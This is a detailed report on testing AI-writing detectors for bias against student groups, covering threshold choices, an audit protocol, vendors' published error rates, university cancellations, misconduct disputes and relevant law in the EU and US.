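*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) calls this included-variable bias and illustrates it with an employment case. The Duke Power Company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees and had little to do with the work. A study that compared only employees with the same education would have found a smaller racial gap, because the diploma rule caused the gap. In the paper's analysis of 2.2 million police stops in New York, racial gaps in searches were much larger after controlling only for the estimated risk that a person carried a weapon than after controlling for every recorded variable.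 Leaving out a relevant variable can also mislead, so some matching is still needed.

For a detector, the university can match on conditions it sets, such as the assignment, but should not match on predictability, vocabulary or grammar when measuring harm. Matching on length makes the comparison fairer if one group wrote shorter texts only because it had a different assignment, but it hides a real disadvantage if the group's members write less in answer to the same question.

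The evaluator should therefore publish the unmatched rates first, because they describe the risk students face, and then use matched comparisons to look for a cause. If the gap disappears when students are compared on the same assignment, the university may be able to fix it by changing an assignment or not using the detector on it. If the gap disappears only after matching on predictability, the detector is the problem.

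### One strict threshold or a threshold for each group

If a detector flags one group too often, the university could raise the threshold for that group alone. Garland recommends separate thresholds for each combination of group and task, and argues that a single threshold is unfair to large parts of the student population. The university could also raise the threshold for everyone until the worst-affected group's rate is acceptable.

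The table compares these options for a group whose human texts score 0.5 standard deviations higher than other students'. Its figures are based on two assumptions: AI texts get the same scores whoever submits them, and a threshold that flags 1 per cent of other students' human texts catches 80 per cent of AI texts.

| Thresholds | Other students: human texts flagged | Group: human texts flagged | Other students: AI texts caught | Group: AI texts caught |
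|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, set for other students | 1% | 3.4% | 80% | 80% |
| Separate | 1% | 1% | 80% | 63% |
| One, set for the group | 0.2% | 1% | 63% | 63% |

Separate thresholds for each group catch more AI texts overall than a single strict one. But they raise the same objections as separate scoring models, because an essay's result would depend on who submitted it, and the university would need to record which groups each student belongs to.

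Separate thresholds also need a lot of data. With 99 human texts from a group, the only way to aim for a 1 per cent false positive rate is to set the threshold at their highest score. About one time in twenty, that threshold will flag more than 3 per cent of the group's future human texts. *IdeaLens* (2026) sets a threshold only where at least 25 false positives are expected in the calibration sample, so a 1 per cent threshold requires at least 2,500 human texts per group.

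*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also objects to the whole aim on philosophical grounds. It argues that false positive rates do not matter in themselves, and that fairness gives no reason to adjust thresholds to make them equal. It is more important, on this view, that a given score means the same thing for every group. This is a serious argument about predictions, but it is less convincing for accusations. In the earlier example, a flag was right 90 per cent of the time in both groups, but innocent members of group B were three times as likely to be flagged as those in group A because other people in their group used AI more often.

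Thresholds that depend on the text rather than the writer avoid some of these problems, because the same essay always gets the same verdict. Janga and Zhan set a threshold for each range of lengths, which held the average false positive rate at about 5 per cent at every length they tested. They also let the detector give no verdict at lengths where it catches too few AI texts. At 200 tokens or fewer, the best of their three detectors caught 59 per cent of AI texts, so a university that required 80 per cent would get no verdicts on texts that short.

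Finer divisions are less promising. *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues, 2025) set 60 thresholds according to a text's length, formality, sentiment and the personality type that software inferred from it. The largest difference in false positive rates between groups fell from 0.95 to 0.43, which still leaves some writers far more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Accuracy stayed at about 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The training data averaged only about 160 human texts per threshold, so many of the thresholds were probably imprecise.

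Changing thresholds cannot make a group's writing easier to tell apart from AI text. Garland expresses this as an inequality:

group's false positive rate ≥ share of AI texts caught − distance

The distance runs from 0, if the group's texts and AI texts are impossible to tell apart, to 1, if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.7, a detector that catches 80 per cent of AI texts must wrongly flag at least 10 per cent of the group's texts. The inequality is correct, but nobody knows the distances. Garland's example of a 7.5 per cent false positive rate assumes that 10 per cent of students write almost exactly like AI (a distance of 0.05). If a detector caught 80 per cent of AI texts in a test, with an average false positive rate of 1 per cent, at most 1.3 per cent of students could write that much like AI. The size of the problem therefore has to be measured, as Garland also recommends.

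For misconduct cases, a single strict threshold for each type of assignment is the better choice. It treats identical texts the same way, requires no record of anyone's group, and reduces false accusations for everyone, but it also misses more AI texts. If the worst-affected group scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than other students instead of 0.5, the strict threshold would catch only about 26 per cent of AI texts, and it would be better for the university not to use the detector for that assignment.

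### A specimen protocol

The protocol and results table below are original to this report and are not a published standard. They build on Garland's audit and the practices of testing programmes. The 2 per cent limit is an example, and a university should choose its own based on what happens to a student whose work is flagged.

1. **Define the use.** Record the detector's version and settings, the operating threshold, the assignments and minimum length it will cover, what follows a flag, and which kinds of AI help the rules allow.
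2. **Name the groups and limits.** List the groups and the reasons for choosing them. Set a maximum false positive rate of 2 per cent for every group on every assignment type, and investigate any gap between groups whose 95 per cent interval excludes zero.
3. **Collect human texts.** Take one text per writer from before ChatGPT's release, with about 2,300 from each main group where possible. Add about 300 supervised texts from each main group as a check on current writing.
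4. **Run the detector.** Submit the files exactly as staff would submit coursework, without changing the threshold afterwards.
5. **Count the flags.** Report unmatched rates for every group, with exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals, which remain valid when flags are rare. Then compare groups within each assignment.
6. **Test AI texts.** Have several current AI models complete the same assignments and report the share that the detector catches. Report AI-edited human texts separately.
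7. **Apply the rule.** A group is within the limit if its whole interval is below 2 per cent, and outside it if the whole interval is above. Any other result is inconclusive, and staff do not act on flags for that assignment until there is more evidence.
8. **Repeat the test.** Run the stored texts again after every update and at least once a year, adding new supervised texts and output from new AI models.

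The figures in this example are invented.

| Group and assignment | Human texts | Flagged | False positive rate | 95 per cent interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-language writers, essays | 3,000 | 24 | 0.8% | 0.5% to 1.2% | Within the limit |
| Second-language writers, essays | 2,400 | 31 | 1.3% | 0.9% to 1.8% | Within the limit |
| Students with a registered disability, essays | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.0% to 3.7% | Inconclusive; collect about 450 more texts before using the detector on essays |
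| First-language writers, template reports | 900 | 36 | 4.0% | 2.8% to 5.5% | Outside the limit; do not use the detector |
| Second-language writers, template reports | 600 | 27 | 4.5% | 3.0% to 6.5% | Outside the limit; do not use the detector |

On essays, the gap between first- and second-language writers is 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −0.1 to 1.0. Because the interval includes zero, the gap may be due to chance. On template reports, both groups far exceed the limit by similar amounts, which suggests that the template causes more of the false flags than first language does.

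## Buying and using a detector: who can demand the evidence

When an American state buys a scoring engine, several people can ask for results by group. Its technical advisers read the evaluation, federal reviewers examine its tests, and its lawyers can require the analysis in the contract. A university or school buying a detector usually has no such advisers. It also has no shared professional standard to cite, because the testing *Standards* were not written for detector flags, which are not test scores.

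The vendor also controls most of the data. A testing programme can obtain the responses and the human ratings, but a detector's vendor chooses the training texts, sets the threshold and decides when to change the model. Chambers and Kelley point out that companies with large proprietary models rarely disclose their data sources. Turnitin declined to let journalists test its detector for Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*. Early customers could not switch off the score in one Turnitin product, according to Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool*, although administrators now can.

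### What the vendors publish

The false positive rates below are the vendors' own figures.

| Vendor and model | Second-language writers | First-language writers | Students with disabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin, model launched December 2023 | 0.86% | 0.87% | No figure |
| GPTZero 5.0, November 2026 | 0 of 13,461 texts | 0 of 4,097 texts | 0 of 1,172 texts |
| Pangram, April 2025 | 8 of 25,021 texts (0.032%) | 0.00% | No figure |

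The Turnitin figures come from a white paper on the company's own test of about 9,000 texts from three public collections (Turnitin, 2024). If half the texts were by second-language writers, the margin of error on the gap between the two groups is about 0.4 percentage points, so the test rules out a large difference on texts like these. But most of the second-language texts were short persuasive or informative pieces, similar to secondary-school essays. When Turnitin first ran this comparison in 2023, it could not find a public collection of full-length university work by both groups.

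Turnitin also tested the model on 719,877 student papers from before 2019 and found a false positive rate of 0.51 per cent. It did not publish that result by group. It may not know the writers' first languages, but a breakdown by country or subject would still be useful.

Turnitin changed the architecture of its English model in October 2026. Its current FAQ states an overall false positive rate of under 1 per cent. The company answers a question about bias against second-language writers by saying that it included them in its training data, but this is not evidence that the detector's error rates are the same for them as for other writers. Updates also complicate appeals, because a panel that reruns an essay may be testing a different detector from the one that flagged it. Old reports keep their old scores, and a paper has to be resubmitted to get a new one, according to Turnitin's *AI writing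 detection model*, which lists the changes.

GPTZero publishes more, including a test on 10,402 American school essays, 914 of them by English learners, in which the detector labelled every essay as human. The true rate of false flags is therefore probably below 0.33 per cent for similar essays by English learners, and below 0.26 per cent for those by students with disabilities, who wrote 1,172 of the essays. These would be excellent results by any standard in use. The essays came from a part of PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection, that GPTZero had kept out of training. If the company trained the detector on the rest of the collection, the test essays were similar to the training data, and the detector might do worse on a university's own assignments.

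GPTZero compares its 2026 results with Turnitin's 2023 rates of 1.4 and 1.3 per cent, but Turnitin's 2024 figures were lower. In its technology description, GPTZero also says it trained a model to predict whether a text is by a second-language writer before judging whether AI wrote it. A buyer should ask what happens when that first model fails to recognise a second-language writer.

Emi (2025), the source of Pangram's figures, writes in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* that the rate of 0.032 per cent is not significantly higher than the company's general rate of 0.01 per cent. This appears to be wrong, because a detector with a true rate of 0.01 per cent would flag eight or more of 25,021 texts only about once in 230 tries. The difference is tiny in practice, about two extra false flags per 10,000 texts, but the company had the data to report it correctly. Pangram has since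 released Pangram 4 and claims an overall false positive rate of 0.0041 per cent, based on its own benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

A scoring evaluation would also require results for each type of assignment, intervals for every group, limits agreed in advance, and enough detail for an outsider to repeat the analysis. GPTZero comes closest, since it offers researchers its raw predictions. None of the three documents gives results by group for university coursework, which a university needs.

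### Universities that switched detectors off

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's detector in February 2026. Davis's memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (2026), gave three reasons: false positives, distress from false accusations, and students' inability to see the detector's report before their instructor did. The university had run 148,547 pieces of work through the detector in one term, and Davis calculated that a false positive rate of 1 per cent would mean about 1,485 were wrongly flagged. This is an upper estimate for that rate because it assumes that people wrote all the work. At the 0.51 per cent rate that Turnitin measured on older papers, the number would be about 760.

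The discussion in Washington State University's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) includes complaints from some staff that the cancellation came mid-semester and that some courses cannot replace written assignments with supervised ones.

Other universities have given similar reasons. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research on unreliability and on bias against students whose first language is not English. Curtin University in Australia disabled the feature from January 2026 and, in its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025), mentioned trust and redesigning assessments. Three of the nine South African universities that spoke to ITWeb had moved away from detectors. One was the University of the Free State. Its deputy vice-chancellor, Anthea Rhoda,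 called the technology's results "contested", according to Nova News' *UFS to stop AI detection software across all faculties*.

A working group at Mount Royal University (2026) in Canada set out the fullest case against using detectors. Its evidence on accuracy is weaker than its argument about proof, because it relies mainly on tests of detectors from 2023 and 2024, and newer commercial products have made far fewer errors in independent tests. The argument about proof depends less on the error rate. Unlike a plagiarism report, which identifies a source that the student and the panel can both read, a detector's score gives them nothing to check. The score's meaning also depends on how many students in the course used AI, which nobody knows.

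Some contracts end for reasons other than accuracy. The University of Southampton will not renew its Turnitin contract because proposed terms would have let the company train AI services on students' work, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026). Turnitin denies the accusations.

### Universities that keep them, and what regulators advise

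Universities that keep detectors nearly always forbid staff from relying on them alone. Lakehead University's *Use of AI Detection Tools in Academic Integrity Investigations* allows a result only as a supplement to more reliable evidence. The University of Melbourne describes Turnitin as one piece of evidence, although its student union, UMSU, reports that students and tutors tell "a more complicated story". The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* reminds staff that the university has the burden of proof and that a lack of drafts is not a sign of guilt.

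Nobody requires an Australian university to show a detector's error rates by group before using it. The regulator, TEQSA, permits detectors but does not recommend using them on their own, according to the national broadcaster, ABC. More than a dozen institutions told ABC they used detectors, and all said the technology was never the sole evidence. TEQSA's web page of AI resources, part of *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, describes its case studies as examples and "not intended as guidance".

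The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, comes closest to demanding such evidence. In July 2025 it urged universities to consider whether detectors might be biased against disabled students or those whose first language is not English, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. The OIA acts on individual complaints after the harm has occurred, and its *Casework note complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct* describes their number as low. Still, a university that has never looked for bias now risks losing a complaint partly for that reason.

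American universities have mostly written their own rules. In *AI and plagiarism in higher education*, the law firm Steptoe advises them to treat a flag as a reason to investigate and to let students challenge the detector's reliability.

### Two disputes that began with a flag

*Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes an OIA case in which a student accused of misconduct told the panel that English was their second language and that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint and found, among other things, that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

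The other dispute reached a New York court. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. His professor gave it zero and reported him, citing a Turnitin score of 100 per cent. Newby denied using AI and sent results from two other detectors that rated the essay as human. The university found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The officer who made that finding then rejected his appeal.

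In January 2026 Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, held that the decision lacked a valid basis, partly because the professor later wrote an email that undermined the accusation. The university had also denied Newby an adviser, ignored his evidence and made the appeal meaningless. Adelphi had defended Turnitin as "reliable, accurate and an important tool", according to Newsday, and argued that the professor had also considered the essay's content.

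Marber did not rule on the detector's accuracy or on disability discrimination. The case therefore gives universities a reason to run fair hearings, but little reason to test a detector on autistic students' writing. Disputes can also arise without detectors. Steptoe contrasts the case with *Yang v. Neprash* (2025), in which an expelled University of Minnesota doctoral student lost. The accusation rested on a professor's reading of his exam answers, and the court found that he had received detailed notice, an advocate and a full chance to respond.

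### Whether human review makes a flag safe

Vendors and universities often respond to evidence of bias by saying that a flag only prompts a person to look more closely. Turnitin tells instructors not to act on its score alone. If reviewers always reached the right conclusion, a falsely flagged student would lose some time and feel some worry but would never face a penalty.

Washington State already had a rule against relying on a detector alone. Even so, in 33 per cent of the AI cases that reached its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025, the board found the student not responsible because the accuser had offered only a detector's result. The boards enforced the rule in these cases, but only at the last stage, after an instructor had made an accusation based on the flag alone. The figure does not include students who accepted a penalty without a hearing, and it does not show how many of the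 cleared students had used AI.

An investigation can also do harm before anyone reaches a decision. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90 per cent of them involving AI, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). A deputy vice-chancellor called those figures "substantially overstated" but said the university had dismissed about a quarter of referrals. One nursing student waited six months with results withheld from her transcript while she applied for graduate jobs.

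What the reviewer looks at matters a great deal. Stowe and colleagues' three professional judges could not tell student essays from AI ones by reading them. Suppose a detector correctly flags 80 AI texts and wrongly flags 18 human ones, and a reviewer who guesses clears half of each group. That leaves 40 correct accusations and 9 false ones, so the share of accusations that are false does not change. Some people do better than guessing. Davis cites research in which frequent users of AI outperformed novices, though even experts could wrongly flag 4 per cent or more of human texts.

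Reviewers may also read an essay differently once they know it was flagged. Mark Bassett of Charles Sturt University and colleagues argue that formal vocabulary and predictable structure, which staff learn to treat as signs of AI, are common in ordinary academic prose. Future Campus' *AI Detection Flaws Reviewed* reports Bassett's warning about confirmation bias. The warning is based on argument rather than measurement, but the synonym case is a plausible example. A university could measure the effect by randomly flagging essays written under supervision and comparing how often reviewers refer the flagged and unflagged ones.

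Drafts, notes and an interview give a reviewer information that the detector did not have, so they can correct its errors, but they can also add bias. For example, an interview in English is harder for someone who writes the language better than they speak it. If members of one group are twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, and then twice as likely to fail the interview, they are four times as likely to be wrongly found guilty. Staff may also choose whose work to check, and Emi warns that some may run a detector more often on work by non-native speakers. A university that relies on human review should therefore record flags, referrals and findings for each group, as well as testing the software.

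### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists several uses in education. One clause covers AI that evaluates learning outcomes, including engines that score exam essays. Another covers AI that monitors students and detects prohibited behaviour "during tests", such as software that watches candidates through a webcam.

A detector used on coursework does not clearly fall under either clause. It looks for prohibited behaviour, but an essay written at home over three weeks is not obviously a test, though a take-home exam is closer to one. The detector does not judge how much a student has learned either, although a flag can turn a good mark into a zero. A provider could claim an exemption for systems that only prepare for a human assessment and do not materially influence the decision. That exemption would be hard to defend where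 staff routinely act on the flag, and it is unavailable if the system profiles people. The Act's text supports both readings, so a buyer should ask the vendor for its legal classification in writing.

Under the high-risk classification, a provider must examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for the specific groups on which it will be used. They must also enable the people overseeing the system to guard against relying on it too readily. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so, like the testing standards, it requires evidence but not equal results.

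These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including education.

### Civil-rights law in the United States

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which covers nearly all American universities and state schools. Other federal laws protect students with disabilities. In November 2024 the Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights published examples of AI use that could lead it to open an investigation. One involved a detector that often mislabelled the work of non-native English speakers.

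These laws apply equally to scoring engines, but they currently create little pressure. Only government agencies can enforce the Title VI rules against unintended disparities, and an April 2025 executive order made such cases a low priority. A student would have a stronger claim with evidence that a university intentionally treated people differently, for example by checking only international students' essays.

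### Questions for a buyer

No outside body is likely to ask for the evidence, so the buyer has to ask for it before signing, when the vendor has the most reason to answer.

1. Which version do the published results by group describe, and is it the version that staff will use?
2. What is the false positive rate for each group at the operating threshold, on how many texts, and does it count "mixed" labels?
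3. Did the company train the detector on any of the test texts, or on others from the same collections?
4. What share of AI texts does it catch at the same threshold?
5. May the university test the detector on its own archived essays, publish the results, and repeat the test before each update?
6. Does the software guess a writer's first language or any other characteristic, and how does that affect the verdict?
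7. Will the company keep students' work or use it to train AI?
8. Can an accused student see the full report, and can a panel reproduce it months later?

The fifth question matters most, because a university that can run its own test depends much less on the vendor's answers to the others. If the vendor refuses to allow a test, the university cannot check the detector's error rates on its own students and should not use the detector in misconduct cases.
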